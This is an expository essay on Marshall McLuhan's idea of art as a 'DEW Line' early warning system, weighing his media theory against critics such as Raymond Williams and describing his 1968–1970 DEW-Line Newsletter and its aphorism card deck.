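# Marshall McLuhan on artists as an early warning system, and his DEW-Line Newsletter

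## Why McLuhan thought people miss the effects of new technology

Marshall McLuhan (1911–1980) was a Canadian professor of English who became one of the world's most famous media theorists in the 1960s. He thought that people, except for artists, cannot see what a new technology is doing to them while they live with it. He therefore believed art could warn a society of the changes its own inventions were about to cause. He compared art to the Distant Early Warning Line, or DEW Line, a chain of radar stations that the United States and Canada built across the Arctic in the 1950s, and he used the name for a newsletter for executives and officials. Such warnings would be of little use if people could already see these effects, so his argument depends heavily on the claim that they cannot.

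McLuhan came from Edmonton, Alberta. He entered the University of Manitoba to study engineering, switched to literature, and went on to Cambridge, where he studied under the critics I. A. Richards and F. R. Leavis. *Essential McLuhan* (McLuhan and Zingrone, 1995), an anthology co-edited by his son Eric, places him in the tradition of the modernist writers James Joyce, T. S. Eliot, Ezra Pound and Wyndham Lewis. In his first teaching job, at Wisconsin in 1936, he could not understand his American students, so he took up popular culture to reach them. He taught at the University of Toronto from 1946. *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) and *Understanding Media* (1964) brought him a public well outside the university. According to the magazine Playboy (1969), which published a long interview with him, General Motors paid him a large fee to tell it that cars were a thing of the past.

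### Medium, environment and sense ratios

McLuhan used the word "medium" for any technology that extends the human body or senses, "from clothing to the computer", as he told Playboy. The wheel is a medium because it extends the foot. His best-known sentence, "the medium is the message", refers to the changes such an extension brings, regardless of what people do with it. One example in *Understanding Media* is the railway. People already travelled and had wheels and roads, but the railway made travel faster and increased its scale, which produced new kinds of cities, work and leisure. These changes were the railway's message, and they happened in the tropics and in the north, whatever freight, or content, the trains carried.

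McLuhan used "environment" to mean the conditions that a technology creates once it is in general use. He thought these conditions affected perception itself, with each new medium altering a person's balance among sight, hearing, touch and the other senses, which he called the sense ratios. He treated total sensation as fixed ("Sensation is always 100 per cent"), with only each sense's share varying. If a medium intensifies sound, touch, taste and sight must all adjust at once. In his view, the phonetic alphabet and later print had given sight an unnatural dominance in the West, and electric media were now ending that dominance.

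### How the change goes unseen

McLuhan's explanation starts with the idea that a body under pressure it cannot locate or avoid will isolate the part that hurts. He took this idea from Hans Selye, who developed the theory of stress, and Adolphe Jonas, a medical writer on irritation. In McLuhan's example, writing and money sped up trade, which increased the loads on human feet, so people handed the foot's work over to the wheel. The wheel relieved the strain but also amplified the foot's function, and he claimed that the nervous system can bear such amplification only by going numb. He interpreted the myth of Narcissus in the same way, linking the name to "narcosis". In his reading, Narcissus mistook his reflection for another person rather than falling in love with himself, and people likewise fail to recognize their tools as extensions of themselves.

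Once a technology has spread everywhere, people have nothing left to contrast it with. McLuhan (1964) wrote in *The New Media and the Arts*, "The environmental is also the unnoticeable." Nature had been the unnoticed background of life until industry surrounded it, and then people began to look at it.

McLuhan thought people miss a medium's effects because they attend to its content, which he held is always another, usually older, medium. He said people don't notice electric light as a medium until it spells out a brand name, and then they notice only the name. He compared content to the meat a burglar brings to distract a watchdog. His main example was television. In *The Relation of Environment to Anti-Environment*, McLuhan (1966) argued that television's content was the earlier environment, "the photograph and the movie in particular", and that viewers could perceive television only through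 that content. They therefore argued about the films and serials it showed. People had considered film vulgar while it was the dominant medium, but they came to treat it as art once television had surrounded it.

His favourite example was *Bonanza*, an American television western about a ranching family. In *Television in a New Light*, reproduced in the blog post *DEW Line* (2008), McLuhan calls the programme "the world just behind, where people feel safe", and puts its weekly audience at 350 million in 62 countries. These viewers were using the newest medium to look at the nineteenth century. He thought they also did most of their thinking in nineteenth-century terms. For example, a child who got information from everywhere at once at home went to a school that divided knowledge into subjects and periods, much as a factory divides work.

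McLuhan called this habit the rear-view mirror. He told Playboy that people are conscious only of the environment that came before their own, because an environment becomes fully visible only when a new one has replaced it; "thus we are always one step behind in our view of the world." The industrial age looked back to the countryside, the Renaissance to Rome, and Rome to Greece. In his 1966 essay *The Crack in the Rear-View Mirror*, McLuhan called this habit "a fateful sensory trait of mankind" and added the revival of Batman as an example, since the adults then watching and running television had read the comics as boys.

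McLuhan did not reconcile his two explanations, which differ on when people stop noticing a technology. Numbness, as he describes it in *Understanding Media*, can set in on first contact, like the spell of a melody in its opening bars. Invisibility through spread comes only once the technology is everywhere, which would leave an early period when ordinary people might notice what was happening. His own history suggests that they did notice, since he says in *Television in a New Light* that people abominated the new mechanical world as monstrous. His claim can probably be saved by narrowing it to say that people see the new machine, and often hate it, but misjudge what it will do to habits and institutions that seem unrelated to it.

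A passage in chapter 7 of *Understanding Media* supports the narrower reading. McLuhan describes new media as "huge collective surgery carried out on the social body" without antiseptics. People watch the point where a technology is applied, but "the area of impact and incision is numb", and the change takes place in the rest of the system. His two deliberately odd examples are that the effect of radio is visual and the effect of the photograph is auditory. This is useful advice for anyone trying to anticipate a technology's effects, since it directs attention away from the task the technology was built for. It also makes the theory hard to disprove, because if the effects may appear anywhere except at the point of use, almost any later social change can count as one of them.

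### The evidence for sense ratios

The most scientific-sounding part of McLuhan's account is also the weakest. He conceded in *Understanding Media* that Selye and Jonas had not set out to explain technology, so he was only drawing an analogy between media and illness. He also cited the audiac, a dental device that plays noise through headphones until the patient stops feeling the drill. The audiac is evidence that one strong stimulus can mask another while it lasts, but not that years of listening to the radio rearrange the senses of a population.

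For evidence about whole societies, McLuhan relied on writers such as the psychiatrist J. C. Carothers, who had described the effects of literacy on African peoples in a 1953 book for the World Health Organization. In such comparisons, it is very hard to separate the effects of reading from those of schools, wage labour and colonial rule, because they tended to arrive together.

For *Television in the Lives of Our Children*, the communications researcher Wilbur Schramm found places that television had not yet reached and ran tests there. McLuhan approved of the choice of places but dismissed the results, because Schramm had measured programme preferences, viewing time and vocabulary. He said the same methods would have found nothing about the effects of print in 1500. He may be right, but he proposes no other measure in the passage.

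Even when McLuhan made a measurable claim, he tended not to measure it. He asserted that children since television read with their eyes five inches from the page, but gave no figure for children before television. In the 1966 essay he wrote that adding 200 lines to the television picture would help to preserve "our visual and cultural values". High-definition television has since added more than 500 lines to the 525 of the old American standard, but nobody can tell whether it had that effect without knowing what a visual value is and how to count it. He also allowed that the same medium could have opposite effects, with television making Europeans more visual and Americans less so, depending on the ratios each began with. Testing this would require knowing those ratios beforehand.

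Later neuroscience lends McLuhan some support, since training does alter the brain, and learning to read is among the better-studied examples. But his claim was much more specific. He held that the total amount of sensation is fixed, so that one sense gains only at the expense of the others, and that every medium, from the wheel to television, shifts the balance in a characteristic way. Evidence that brains adapt to what people do with them would fit many rival theories as well as his. His observation that people attend to content and overlook the medium is easier to defend, because it does not depend on sense ratios.

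### The charge of determinism

The most influential objection came from Raymond Williams, a Welsh critic and Marxist historian of culture. In *Television*, Williams (1974) defined technological determinism as the view that inventions emerge from research by a logic of their own and then set the conditions for how everyone lives. He thought this got the history wrong. Inventors had television as a definite goal by the 1880s, but for decades they attracted little money because investors wanted communications for business and transport. The electric telegraph had already followed that pattern. The British Admiralty turned away an inventor who approached it in 1816, and the growth of the railways later made the need clear. Williams argued that people look for technologies "with certain purposes and practices already in mind", so an explanation that begins with the finished device leaves out most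 of the causes.

Later in the book Williams criticized McLuhan by name, in pages that Newmedia (2018), in *The Technology as a Cause*, excerpted for an internet mailing list. Williams argued that if the medium is the cause, everything else that people call history is reduced to an effect. On that view, it doesn't matter who owns a television network, what it broadcasts or in whose interest, since "the effect of the medium is the same, whoever controls or uses it". He pointed out that existing authorities select and control nearly all of the instant communication that McLuhan celebrated. Williams thought that a theory that overlooks this ratifies the society we already have.

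McLuhan had answered the general charge before Williams made it. In *The Medium Is the Massage*, McLuhan (1967) wrote that there is "absolutely no inevitability" so long as people are willing to contemplate what is happening. (His estate's dictionary of quotations credits the line to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead.) In *Letter to the Editor of Life magazine*, McLuhan (1966) was more exact, writing that the consequences of a technology for literature are "only inevitable to the extent that they are unforeseen" and that people who recognise them can neutralise them. He evidently meant it, since *The Global Village* (McLuhan and Powers, 1989), published after his death, repeats the thought almost word for word.

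McLuhan's claim that alert people can escape the effects of media answers the charge of fatalism, but it does not really answer Williams, who complained that McLuhan had the causes wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with *Understanding Media*, where McLuhan writes that there is "no way of refusing to comply" with the new sense ratios that television brings about. But Williams overstated his case. McLuhan complains in the same book that people have leased their eyes, ears and nerves to private corporations, so he was not blind to ownership, although he did little with the point. Watershed's *Technological determinism and neuroplasticity* argues that Williams went too far in rejecting every form of determinism, and draws on Williams's own more careful formula, in which social and physical forces "set limits and exert pressures" without controlling the outcome. Something like that seems right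 for technology as well. A medium makes some arrangements easier and others harder, and institutions choose among them.

McLuhan had reason to warn people about the effects of a technology only if he believed that knowing about those effects could change them.

### The radar line

The DEW Line was built to warn of a much more definite threat, Soviet bombers, whose shortest route to North America ran over the Arctic. In 1952 a group of scientists meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recommended building a line of search radars across the Arctic as quickly as possible. In February 1954 the American and Canadian governments agreed to build it. About 25,000 people worked on the project, much of it through the polar winter, and the contractor handed over a working system in April 1957. Its 63 stations stretched about 3,000 miles from Alaska to Baffin Island, roughly along the 69th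 parallel, and a later extension reached Greenland.

The DEW Line gave hours of warning, enough for the United States to get its bombers into the air before an attack reached their bases. This also made a surprise attack less tempting. The warning was useful only if operators could identify what the radar detected. On the Mid-Canada Line, an earlier chain farther south, flocks of birds swamped the signals from aircraft. The DEW Line used conventional radar that could track and characterise a target, and its crews checked unknown aircraft against the flight plans that airliners on polar routes had to file.

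The radars could not detect intercontinental ballistic missiles. In 1958, a year after the line opened, the United States authorised a separate system to detect them. The DEW Line was still used to detect bombers until a newer network replaced it. The formal handover took place in July 1993.

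## How art is supposed to reveal a new environment and give warning

McLuhan thought people could notice their surroundings if something contrasted with them. He called such a thing an anti-environment, or counter-environment, and developed the idea in *The Relation of Environment to Anti-Environment* and other pieces of the mid-1960s. He put it most briefly in a 1970 book, excerpted in Kuhns's *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan’s quotations*: "Without an anti-environment, all environments are invisible." Art was his main example, but other things could also serve as anti-environments. In *Address at Vision '65*, McLuhan (1966) argued that newspapers need crime and other bad news because readers could not see the ground rules of their society without it.

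The idea that art makes familiar things noticeable is older than McLuhan. Coleridge wrote in 1817 of a "film of familiarity" that stops people from seeing the world around them, and Shelley borrowed the phrase. The Russian critic Viktor Shklovsky later argued that making the familiar noticeable was the whole purpose of art, and Bertolt Brecht used the idea in staging his plays. McLuhan applied it to technology and added the claim that art gives warning. That claim needs its own evidence, because a work may help people see the present without helping them foresee what comes next.

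### Two ways an environment becomes visible

An old environment can become an anti-environment without anyone planning it. In a 1966 essay that Kuhns excerpts, McLuhan wrote that each new environment absorbs the older ones and turns them into art forms. His example at Vision '65 was the Romantic movement. Once railways and factories had made the countryside noticeable, he said, poets and painters turned farmland into pastoral verse and landscapes. Railways came too late to have started this, since Wordsworth and Coleridge published *Lyrical Ballads* in 1798 and the Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830. Cotton mills, which were running by the 1770s, fit the dates better.

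A reader of such poetry learns what the countryside is losing and has to infer what the factories are doing. McLuhan told the Vision '65 audience that nobody can perceive the impact of a new technology directly, but that people can watch its effect on older things, as Perseus watched Medusa in a mirror. The warning therefore can't come until the new technology has begun to change the old environment.

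An artist can also make the contrast on purpose. In *The emperor's new clothes*, a later version of the anti-environment essay, McLuhan wrote that artists should correct the bias of their culture's perception, and that they betray this function if they merely repeat the bias. He quoted Picasso, who said he tried to give people an image they did not expect and would even reject. At Vision '65, McLuhan used pop art as one of his examples, describing it as taking the outer environment and putting it in a gallery. In 1964, for instance, Andy Warhol exhibited painted plywood copies of the cartons used to ship Brillo soap pads to supermarkets. The gallery gave people a reason to look at an object that shoppers walked past every week.

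McLuhan was less sure about Pop art than this suggests. In the 1966 essay, as Kuhns records, he wrote that Pop art reminds people they have made a world of images "not to train perceptions or awareness" but to merge with them. That fits the Vision '65 account if the gallery breaks the merger. A harder problem is that, by his own reckoning, television was the new environment of 1964, while factory-made packaging belonged to the mechanical age that television had surrounded. Warhol's cartons would then be an old environment that had turned into art, like the Romantics' farmland. McLuhan gave no rule for telling art that reveals a new environment from an old environment that has become art.

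### From antennae to radar

The modernists McLuhan had studied gave him the idea that artists sense things early. Ezra Pound had called artists "the antennae of the race". The painter and novelist Wyndham Lewis said that the artist "is always engaged in writing a detailed history of the future", because nobody else is aware of the nature of the present. *Factual means of avoiding disaster*, from McLuhan's New Sciences, quotes a 1960 report in which McLuhan was already describing the models an artist makes as practical ways to avert disaster rather than wishful dreams.

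McLuhan gave the fullest version of this idea in chapter 7 of *Understanding Media*, where he quoted Lewis and compared works of art to Noah's arks. He wrote that the artist now tends to move "from the ivory tower to the control tower of society". Air traffic controllers direct aircraft as well as watch them, so McLuhan was claiming a role for artists in running society. The chapter does not mention the DEW Line.

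McLuhan began referring to the DEW Line in public in the autumn of 1965. At Vision '65 he brought greetings "from the country of the DEW line", but here the warning system was Canada, not art. He said the United States was becoming an environment for the whole world, and that Canada could notice this because it was nearby but far enough outside. He called this "a whimsy". Later in the talk he gave an actual DEW Line warning: Canada was holding an election that interested no one, because the old political forms gave people no way to participate, though about three-quarters of registered voters turned out that November.

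The same month, Harper's Magazine published a profile of McLuhan by the critic Richard Schickel, who had talked with him. In it McLuhan says, "I think of Art, at its most significant, as a DEW line", one that can always tell the old culture "what is beginning to happen to it". WIST (2023), a website that checks quotations, traced the sentence to this profile and noted that people often credit it to *Understanding Media*, where it does not appear. Streaming Museum, for example, attributes it to the book and dates it to 1964. The mistake matters because McLuhan claimed in the book that art gives decades of warning, while the profile describes a warning about changes that have already begun.

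McLuhan returned to radar in his introduction to the second edition of *Understanding Media*, which Kuhns dates to 1966. He called art "an early alarm system" that gives people plenty of time to prepare, but he credited the phrase to the Second World War, when radar was new, and did not mention the Arctic line. He said cities had to take down their defensive balloons because they interfered with the radar, and that much of the school curriculum and the arts might have to go for the same reason. The history is doubtful, since Britain flew barrage balloons alongside radar for most of the war and put up a large belt of them against flying bombs in 1944. But the comparison shows that McLuhan expected little art to serve as a warning. He wanted to keep only the art and teaching that helps people perceive their technologies, and he did not explain how to identify it.

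### The argument for early warning

McLuhan did not lay out chapter 7 as a formal argument, but it depends on four claims:

1. Artists notice changes in perception that other people miss.
2. They notice them decades before the changes transform society.
3. Their work contains usable information about those changes.
4. Other people can read that information and act on it in time.

If all four were true, people could turn new art into what McLuhan called "social navigation charts". He said that even a remote chance that he was right would justify a global armistice and a period of stock-taking.

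### Whether artists notice first

Painters and composers plausibly have some advantage here, because they spend their working lives on how things look and sound and have professional reasons to avoid what everyone else is doing. But McLuhan also defined the artist as "the man in any field, scientific or humanistic", who grasps what his actions and new knowledge imply in his own time. He repeated this in a 1973 article that Kuhns excerpts, where the artist in any field is the person who "anticipates the effects" of both. This definition would include a physicist who foresaw the consequences of a discovery and exclude a painter who foresaw nothing. Artists therefore anticipate effects by definition, and the claim that they do so doesn't help anyone identify them.

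McLuhan could reply that he was making two claims, one about how to use the word "artist" and one about where perceptive people tend to be found. The second claim can be tested, and he needed it because he told his readers to study new painting and poetry, not just to find perceptive people. To test it, someone would have to pick the artists before knowing how things turned out and compare them with, say, engineers or journalists, which McLuhan never did. Lewis Lapham, who introduced the 1994 edition of McLuhan's book, defends him differently, arguing that he meant his proposition as a literary trope and not as a scientific theory. That would excuse the loose definition, but it would also make it hard to take literally McLuhan's description of art as "exact information".

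Another problem with the evidence from McLuhan's own time is that artists were reading him. Art historian Alex Kitnick's *Distant Early Warning* (2021) treats McLuhan as a theorist of art as well as media, and traces how he and artists influenced each other. If an artist made work about invisible environments after reading *Understanding Media*, that work is not independent evidence of them.

McLuhan sometimes suggested that artists were losing their advantage. In the second-edition introduction he wrote that technologies now replace one another so fast that "one environment makes us aware of the next", and that they had begun to do the job of art. At Vision '65 he said that slow change had made patterns invisible before electricity, but that at electric speed they become "very easy to perceive". If so, a fast-changing society may need its artists less than a slow-changing one does.

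### Decades ahead, or one technology behind

The evidence for a lead of decades is thin. The only case in the passage is Gustave Flaubert's remark that the war of 1870 "need never have been fought" if people had read his novel *Sentimental Education*. The novel came out in November 1869, only about eight months before France declared war on Prussia. Flaubert also made the remark after the war, with the benefit of hindsight. In McLuhan's defence, the novel follows a group of young Parisians through the 1840s and the revolution of 1848, so Flaubert may have noticed their habits of mind long before he published. But nobody else could use what he had noticed until the book appeared. It is also unclear what new technology he was supposed to be warning about.

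Edgar Allan Poe is a better case. McLuhan told the Vision '65 audience that the detective story was one of the first anticipations of electric technology. Its reader has to put the plot together from clues, much as a newspaper reader makes sense of telegraph reports that have nothing in common except the date. Poe published his first detective story in 1841, three years before Samuel Morse telegraphed from Washington to Baltimore. Inventors had been demonstrating telegraphs since the 1830s, but the telegraph had not yet changed newspapers, so Poe's story did come before the change. Even so, I doubt that any reader in 1841 could have learned from a story about a murder in Paris what the telegraph would do to the press, because the resemblance is visible only to someone who already knows about both.

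McLuhan also described art as behind its time. The journalist Tom Wolfe, who enjoyed McLuhan's oracular tone, quoted him in a 1965 article that Kuhns excerpts: "Art is always one technology behind." McLuhan explained that the content of any age's art is the technology of the age before. This is hard to reconcile with his comparison of art to the DEW Line in the same year, because art that lags behind technology can't give early warning of its effects.

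One way out is to separate what a work depicts from how it depicts it. The Cubists painted familiar things, such as guitars and café tables, but showed several sides of an object at once. In the first chapter of *Understanding Media*, McLuhan connected this with the electric age, in which things happen all at once instead of in sequence. An artist could then be late in subject but early in form. But this lets almost any picture count as early or late, depending on whether one judges its subject or its form and which technology one measures from. Cubism began around 1907, about sixty years after the telegraph and decades before most homes had television. At Vision '65, McLuhan described abstract art as a result of the electric age surrounding the mechanical one, which makes modern painting late again.

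The two ways of making an environment visible remove the contradiction, but neither shows people a technology that has yet to arrive. When an old environment turns into art, the art comes late. When an artist makes a deliberate contrast, the art exposes the environment that people are living in now. This fits Lewis's remark, since his artist can write the history of the future only because he sees the present. McLuhan came close to admitting this in chapter 7, where he wrote that it no longer made sense to call the artist ahead of his time. He argued that technology is also ahead of its time if the measure is people's ability to recognize it. On this reading, the artist seems ahead of his time only because everyone else is slow to recognize the present.

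In a 1966 article that Kuhns excerpts, McLuhan wrote that people in a new environment adopt its way of perceiving easily and without noticing, and that the "psychic and social realignments" baffle them later. An artist who noticed the new habits before then could still give a useful warning, perhaps years ahead of the trouble. This is probably the best version of the claim. It is also closer to what radar does, since the DEW Line could detect only bombers that had already taken off.

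### Whether the warning is usable

McLuhan wrote that experimental art gives people "the exact specifications of coming violence to their own psyches", but his examples are much vaguer. At Vision '65 he said the Beatles were trying to tell people "just how we have changed and in what ways", which describes a change that had already happened. In the second-edition introduction he said that Jean-Paul Sartre, Samuel Beckett and Arthur Miller had shown the futility of blueprints, classified data and "jobs". Someone might leave a Beckett play feeling that a planned career was absurd, but they would not know which careers were in danger, how soon, or that electricity was the cause.

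DEW Line crews relied on flight plans, but McLuhan had no equivalent for art, so he could not tell whether an artist was responding to a new medium or to a war, a rival painter or a bad marriage. He did describe a project that might have helped. His group in Toronto was trying to measure how much light, heat, sound and movement the city's whole population preferred, so that it could record any shift when a new technology arrived. With those figures, someone could check whether artists had reacted to a shift before it appeared in the rest of the population. He told the Vision '65 audience that the experiment was "far too big for us", and he had no results to report.

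His best reply is that art trains perception. In the introduction, in a passage Kuhns also includes, he called art "indispensable perceptual training", and he liked to quote Flaubert's remark that style is a way of seeing. Someone who has looked hard at Warhol's cartons may look harder at the next thing that everyone else ignores. This is believable, but it is a much smaller claim than that art gives warning, because people might become better observers without learning what to expect.

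### Whether anyone can act in time

McLuhan doubted that people would act. He wrote in chapter 7 that no society had ever known enough about its actions to become immune to its own technologies, and that human history was a record of "taking it on the chin". The only conscious adjustments he could find were the "puny and peripheral efforts of artists". He suspected that making celebrities of artists was a way to ignore them. Picasso's method adds to the difficulty, because an image that people reject is hard to use as a warning.

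A few pages later McLuhan gave a counterexample, apparently without noticing. Following the historian Arnold Toynbee, he wrote that England had adapted successfully to Renaissance technology by reviving its medieval parliament, which saved it from the centralization that overtook the continent. If Toynbee was right, societies can adjust to new technology, but artists play no part in this example.

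The same is true of McLuhan's own advice. He thought universities should respond to the rush of students by forming groups of small autonomous colleges instead of growing larger. He also thought the medieval schoolmen could have combined oral and written teaching if they had understood printing. Both ideas are specific enough to argue about, and he reached them by reasoning about media, without drawing on any painting or poem.

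This suggests that the system needed an interpreter, and that McLuhan was doing the job himself. According to *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, he complained in the 1966 essay that schools taught people to judge print but nothing taught them to judge the new electric environments. In chapter 7, he also asked how to put the matter to "those who are in a position to do something about it". Some of them were already asking him. According to an excerpt from Wolfe's profile in New York Magazine (1965), IBM, General Electric and Bell Telephone were flying him in to talk to their executives. Another large corporation had offered him $5,000 for a closed-circuit television lecture on the future uses of its industry's products.

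## The DEW-Line Newsletter, 1968 to 1970

In July 1968 McLuhan began selling subscriptions to the DEW-Line Newsletter, which offered in print what companies had been paying him to say in person. According to Gordon's authorized biography, *MARSHALL McLUHAN* (1997), McLuhan's audiences over the previous year or so had included AT&T, IBM, the Container Corporation of America and the National Housewares Manufacturers Association. The Human Development Corporation of New York published the newsletter. The company's president, Eugene Schwartz, wrote mail-order advertising and collected contemporary art.

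In *Breakthrough Advertising* (1966), Schwartz had taught that an advertisement can't create a desire, only direct one that people already have. Executives in 1968 were afraid of missing something, and an advertisement in the New York Times appealed to that fear with the question "Which technological breakthroughs are completely hidden from your view?" According to the blog post *Marshall McLuhan* (2026), the publicity also invited readers to join "a select group of business, academic and government leaders". Wolfe had summed up companies' thinking as "what if he is right?" in 1965, and executives did not have to believe McLuhan to subscribe.

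McLuhan's son Eric stayed in New York to edit the newsletter. McLuhan himself was recovering from surgery for most of its run. Doctors in New York had removed a benign brain tumour in November 1967. Gordon writes that McLuhan lost his memory of five years' reading and took three years to recover.

### Twenty issues

The Manuscript Division's *H. MARSHALL McLUHAN* (1987), a guide to his papers in Canada's national archives, lists twenty issues of the newsletter. They came out monthly until June 1969 and then every two months until September–October 1970. The first was "Black Is Not a Color" and the last "The University and the City". In other issues McLuhan wrote about communism, high-rise housing, small states, inflation, corporate crime and Spiro Agnew, the American vice-president.

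The format kept changing. Subscribers might get loose papers in a folder, a tabloid newspaper or a booklet, sometimes with posters, records or slides of advertisements, according to the blog post *Bob Dobbs* (2016). In September 1968 they got a "Sensory Training Kit" made up of McLuhan's new book, *War and Peace in the Global Village*, and an accompanying essay. The scholar Gary Genosko, whose notes on the newsletter appear in the blog post *DEW Line*, found that even the University of Toronto's archives lacked a complete set.

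Much less is known about the newsletter as a business. Genosko's notes, the archive's list and Gordon's chapters on these years give no price, number of subscribers or reason for closing. The newsletter may have moved to six issues a year because of disappointing sales, McLuhan's health or the work that such elaborate issues required. There were attempts to expand, and the Manuscript Division lists files on a British version, a European promotion and an "Emergency Strategy Seminar" in the Bahamas in January 1970. McLuhan also put out a series of recordings called "Plattertudes".

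### What McLuhan told subscribers

McLuhan came closest to a checkable forecast in an October 1968 issue he called a "Futuregram". In a passage that Kuhns excerpts, he wrote that educational, political, military and commercial structures were decentralizing, and gave the example of the commuter "who goes downtown to use the telephone". He was describing the present, but he implied that people would eventually stop making the trip.

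Many of them did work from home, about fifty years later. The American engineer Jack Nilles coined "telecommuting" in 1973, but only about 6 per cent of American workers worked mainly from home in 2019. The share rose to about 18 per cent in 2021, during the pandemic, and was still about 14 per cent in 2023. McLuhan noticed something odd about office work before most people did, but a company that gave up its downtown lease in 1968 because of it would have moved far too early. His broader claim has held up less well, since three American companies now supply more than half of the world's cloud computing and the American president alone can still order a nuclear launch.

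The title of the April 1969 issue, "Breakdown as Breakthrough", refers to the idea that people find out how a system works when it fails. A month earlier, McLuhan had published an essay of preliminary observations under the same title. Kuhns records that McLuhan wrote in it that the 1929 crash "revealed the world of economic processes to the entire community." This is a good diagnosis, because in 1934 the economist Simon Kuznets gave Congress the first official estimates of American national income, and Congress created a commission to police the stock market. McLuhan had extended his idea of the anti-environment to accidents, which can make a system noticeable although nobody designed them to, but people learn from an accident too late to avoid it.

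Kuhns quotes two other claims from the essay that can be checked against events. McLuhan wrote that Xerox had "exposed the entire character of copyright". The conflict over photocopying had begun by 1968, when a medical publisher sued the American government over library copies. But Congress did not settle the rules until 1976, so a publisher who took McLuhan seriously would have had seven years to prepare. He also thought television had shown that the 1968 party conventions in Miami and Chicago were "the breakdown of American political parties". He was about half right. The Democrats changed their rules after Chicago, and primary voters took over the choice of nominee from party leaders, but the same two parties still hold nearly every seat in Congress.

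Other statements can't be checked. According to Kuhns, McLuhan wrote that the rise of black power "reveals the character and processes of color TV". He seems to have based this on a pun on "color", and he ignored the reasons black Americans gave for their movement. Williams would later complain about this sort of omission. McLuhan would defend the statement as a probe, his word for a short, provocative statement meant to start inquiry rather than to state a settled belief. That defence is fair for a seminar, where someone can answer back, but a subscriber who wanted to know what was coming couldn't tell which statements McLuhan meant as probes and which he believed.

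In the November 1968 issue, McLuhan wrote that satellites had put the planet "inside a man-made environment", so that the earth was no longer the human environment. His theory implied that people would then begin to notice the earth itself, and many did. Apollo 8's crew photographed the earth rising over the moon the next month, and Americans held the first Earth Day in April 1970. But satellites were only one possible cause. Gaylord Nelson, the senator who proposed Earth Day, was responding to an oil spill off California.

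McLuhan had also been saying much the same thing since before the first satellite. *Planet as art-form before the satellite*, from McLuhan's New Sciences, quotes him writing in 1954, three years before Sputnik, that modern technology "is so comprehensive that it has abolished Nature". He may have foreseen the effect of satellites, but more likely he attached an old idea to the latest invention. In that case the issue is little evidence of what satellites in particular were doing.

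By 1970 McLuhan was writing about fakes. Kuhns (2024), in *MIR-RORING McLUHAN IN THE DIGITAL ERA*, describes "The Genuine Original Imitation Fake" as a whimsical essay on art forgers and other frauds, including the impostor Fred Demara, who boasted that his lies sounded truer than the truth. Kuhns thinks this sounds like Donald Trump. An even closer match came within two years, when McGraw-Hill, one of McLuhan's publishers, bought a fake autobiography of Howard Hughes from the writer Clifford Irving. The essay was timely, but a general interest in fakes would not have helped McGraw-Hill identify this one.

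### The card deck

The newsletter's best-known product is a 1969 deck of playing cards that subscribers received as a bonus. It has the usual 52 cards and two jokers, with aphorisms by McLuhan and others, including the composer John Cage and the comedian W. C. Fields. The blog post *Marshall McLuhan* credits the design to McLuhan and Harley Parker, a painter who often worked with him. Heller, in *Marshall McLuhan, What A Card*, credits Parker, Eric McLuhan and George Thompson, McLuhan's assistant in Toronto.

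Accounts also differ on when subscribers got the deck. The People's Graphic Design Archive's *Marshall McLuhan DEW Line Card Deck* and the 2026 blog post put it with the July 1969 issue, but Genosko puts it with the November–December issue. The best evidence is a letter recorded by Kuhns, in which McLuhan told the advice columnist Ann Landers on 17 December 1969 that "the last issue" had carried "a new deck of playing cards". If the deck had come out in July, two more issues should have appeared by the time he wrote. Late 1969 therefore seems more likely, although McLuhan may have been speaking loosely, and Genosko's date may not be independent evidence because he cites the same letter.

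People could use the deck for ordinary card games or for what the instruction sheet called the Management Game. In the simplest version, a player thinks of a business or personal problem, draws a card and applies its message. A player can also arrange three cards until they see something new in them, or pick a pair that brings out the comic side of the problem. McLuhan told Landers that a chairman could draw one card, such as "Thanks for the mammaries", and ask a whole group to relate it to their "top hang-up".

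Suppose a magazine has millions of readers but is losing its advertisers to television. The publisher draws "The chicken was the egg's idea for getting more eggs", a real card that adapts a line by the novelist Samuel Butler. The publisher has always thought of advertisements as a way to pay for a magazine, but after reading the card might think of the magazine as the advertisers' way of getting customers. Many readers may then cost more to supply than they are worth to advertisers, and the publisher could save money by dropping them.

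The Saturday Evening Post tried this in 1968 by cancelling roughly half its subscriptions, and closed early the next year. Another publisher might draw the same card and decide to charge readers the full cost in order to depend less on advertisers. The card may help both publishers think of something new, but it gives them no reason to prefer one plan to the other.

The scoring is obviously a joke, but it has the same weakness, because it measures how quickly an idea comes and not whether the idea works. A player who has a breakthrough within thirty seconds is "a top Dew Liner", and one who takes three minutes or more should try another problem.

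Eric McLuhan made the best case for the deck, in an account reproduced by the People's Graphic Design Archive. The account is unsigned, but the writer refers to his own remarks in *The Book of Probes*, to which Eric contributed. He called the deck a "bottleneck-breaker" that works by the techniques of poetry rather than logic. He thought it was even better if players found a card annoying, because the annoyance was a wake-up call. He also said that he and his collaborators had not written the cards at random. If someone lays the suits out in four columns from king to ace, the four cards in each row share a theme.

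This could plausibly help, because people who are stuck often keep going back to the same approach, and an irrelevant remark can prompt them to try another. In 1975 the musician Brian Eno and the painter Peter Schmidt published a similar set of cards, *Oblique Strategies*, which recording artists have used ever since. But Eric McLuhan also described artists as a cultural DEW Line and presented the deck in that spirit. The deck can't give warning as radar does, because the order of the cards depends only on the shuffle and not on anything happening in the world.

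Samuel Becker, who taught communications, thought people should read all of McLuhan in roughly the way Eric wanted them to use the cards. About half of Becker's students had become frustrated when they tried to verify the claims in *Understanding Media*. He advised treating McLuhan's work as "a projective test", like the Rorschach inkblots, and using it to stir up ideas of one's own. Gordon quotes this advice with approval. It is sensible, but reading McLuhan this way means giving up on early warning, because what people see in an inkblot comes from them.

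### Warnings on subscription

McLuhan had said that artists pick up the signals, but he mostly sold subscribers his own interpretations. The newsletter included some art. Parker worked on the deck, and the November 1968 issue shared its title with *Through the Vanishing Point*, a book on poems and paintings that Parker and McLuhan published that year. McLuhan might also have counted the slides of advertisements as art, since he called advertising the cave art of the twentieth century. But companies commission advertisements, so executives on the mailing list were partly paying to see work that businesses like theirs had already bought.

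McLuhan compared his method to advertising, which he said starts with the effects and then looks for the causes. "That's how I prophesy," he said, in a remark that Gordon quotes. When he noticed effects around him, he assumed their causes would soon follow. If he worked this way on the newsletter, that would explain why he wrote so much about the present. He could also go wrong with this method, because one effect can have many causes.

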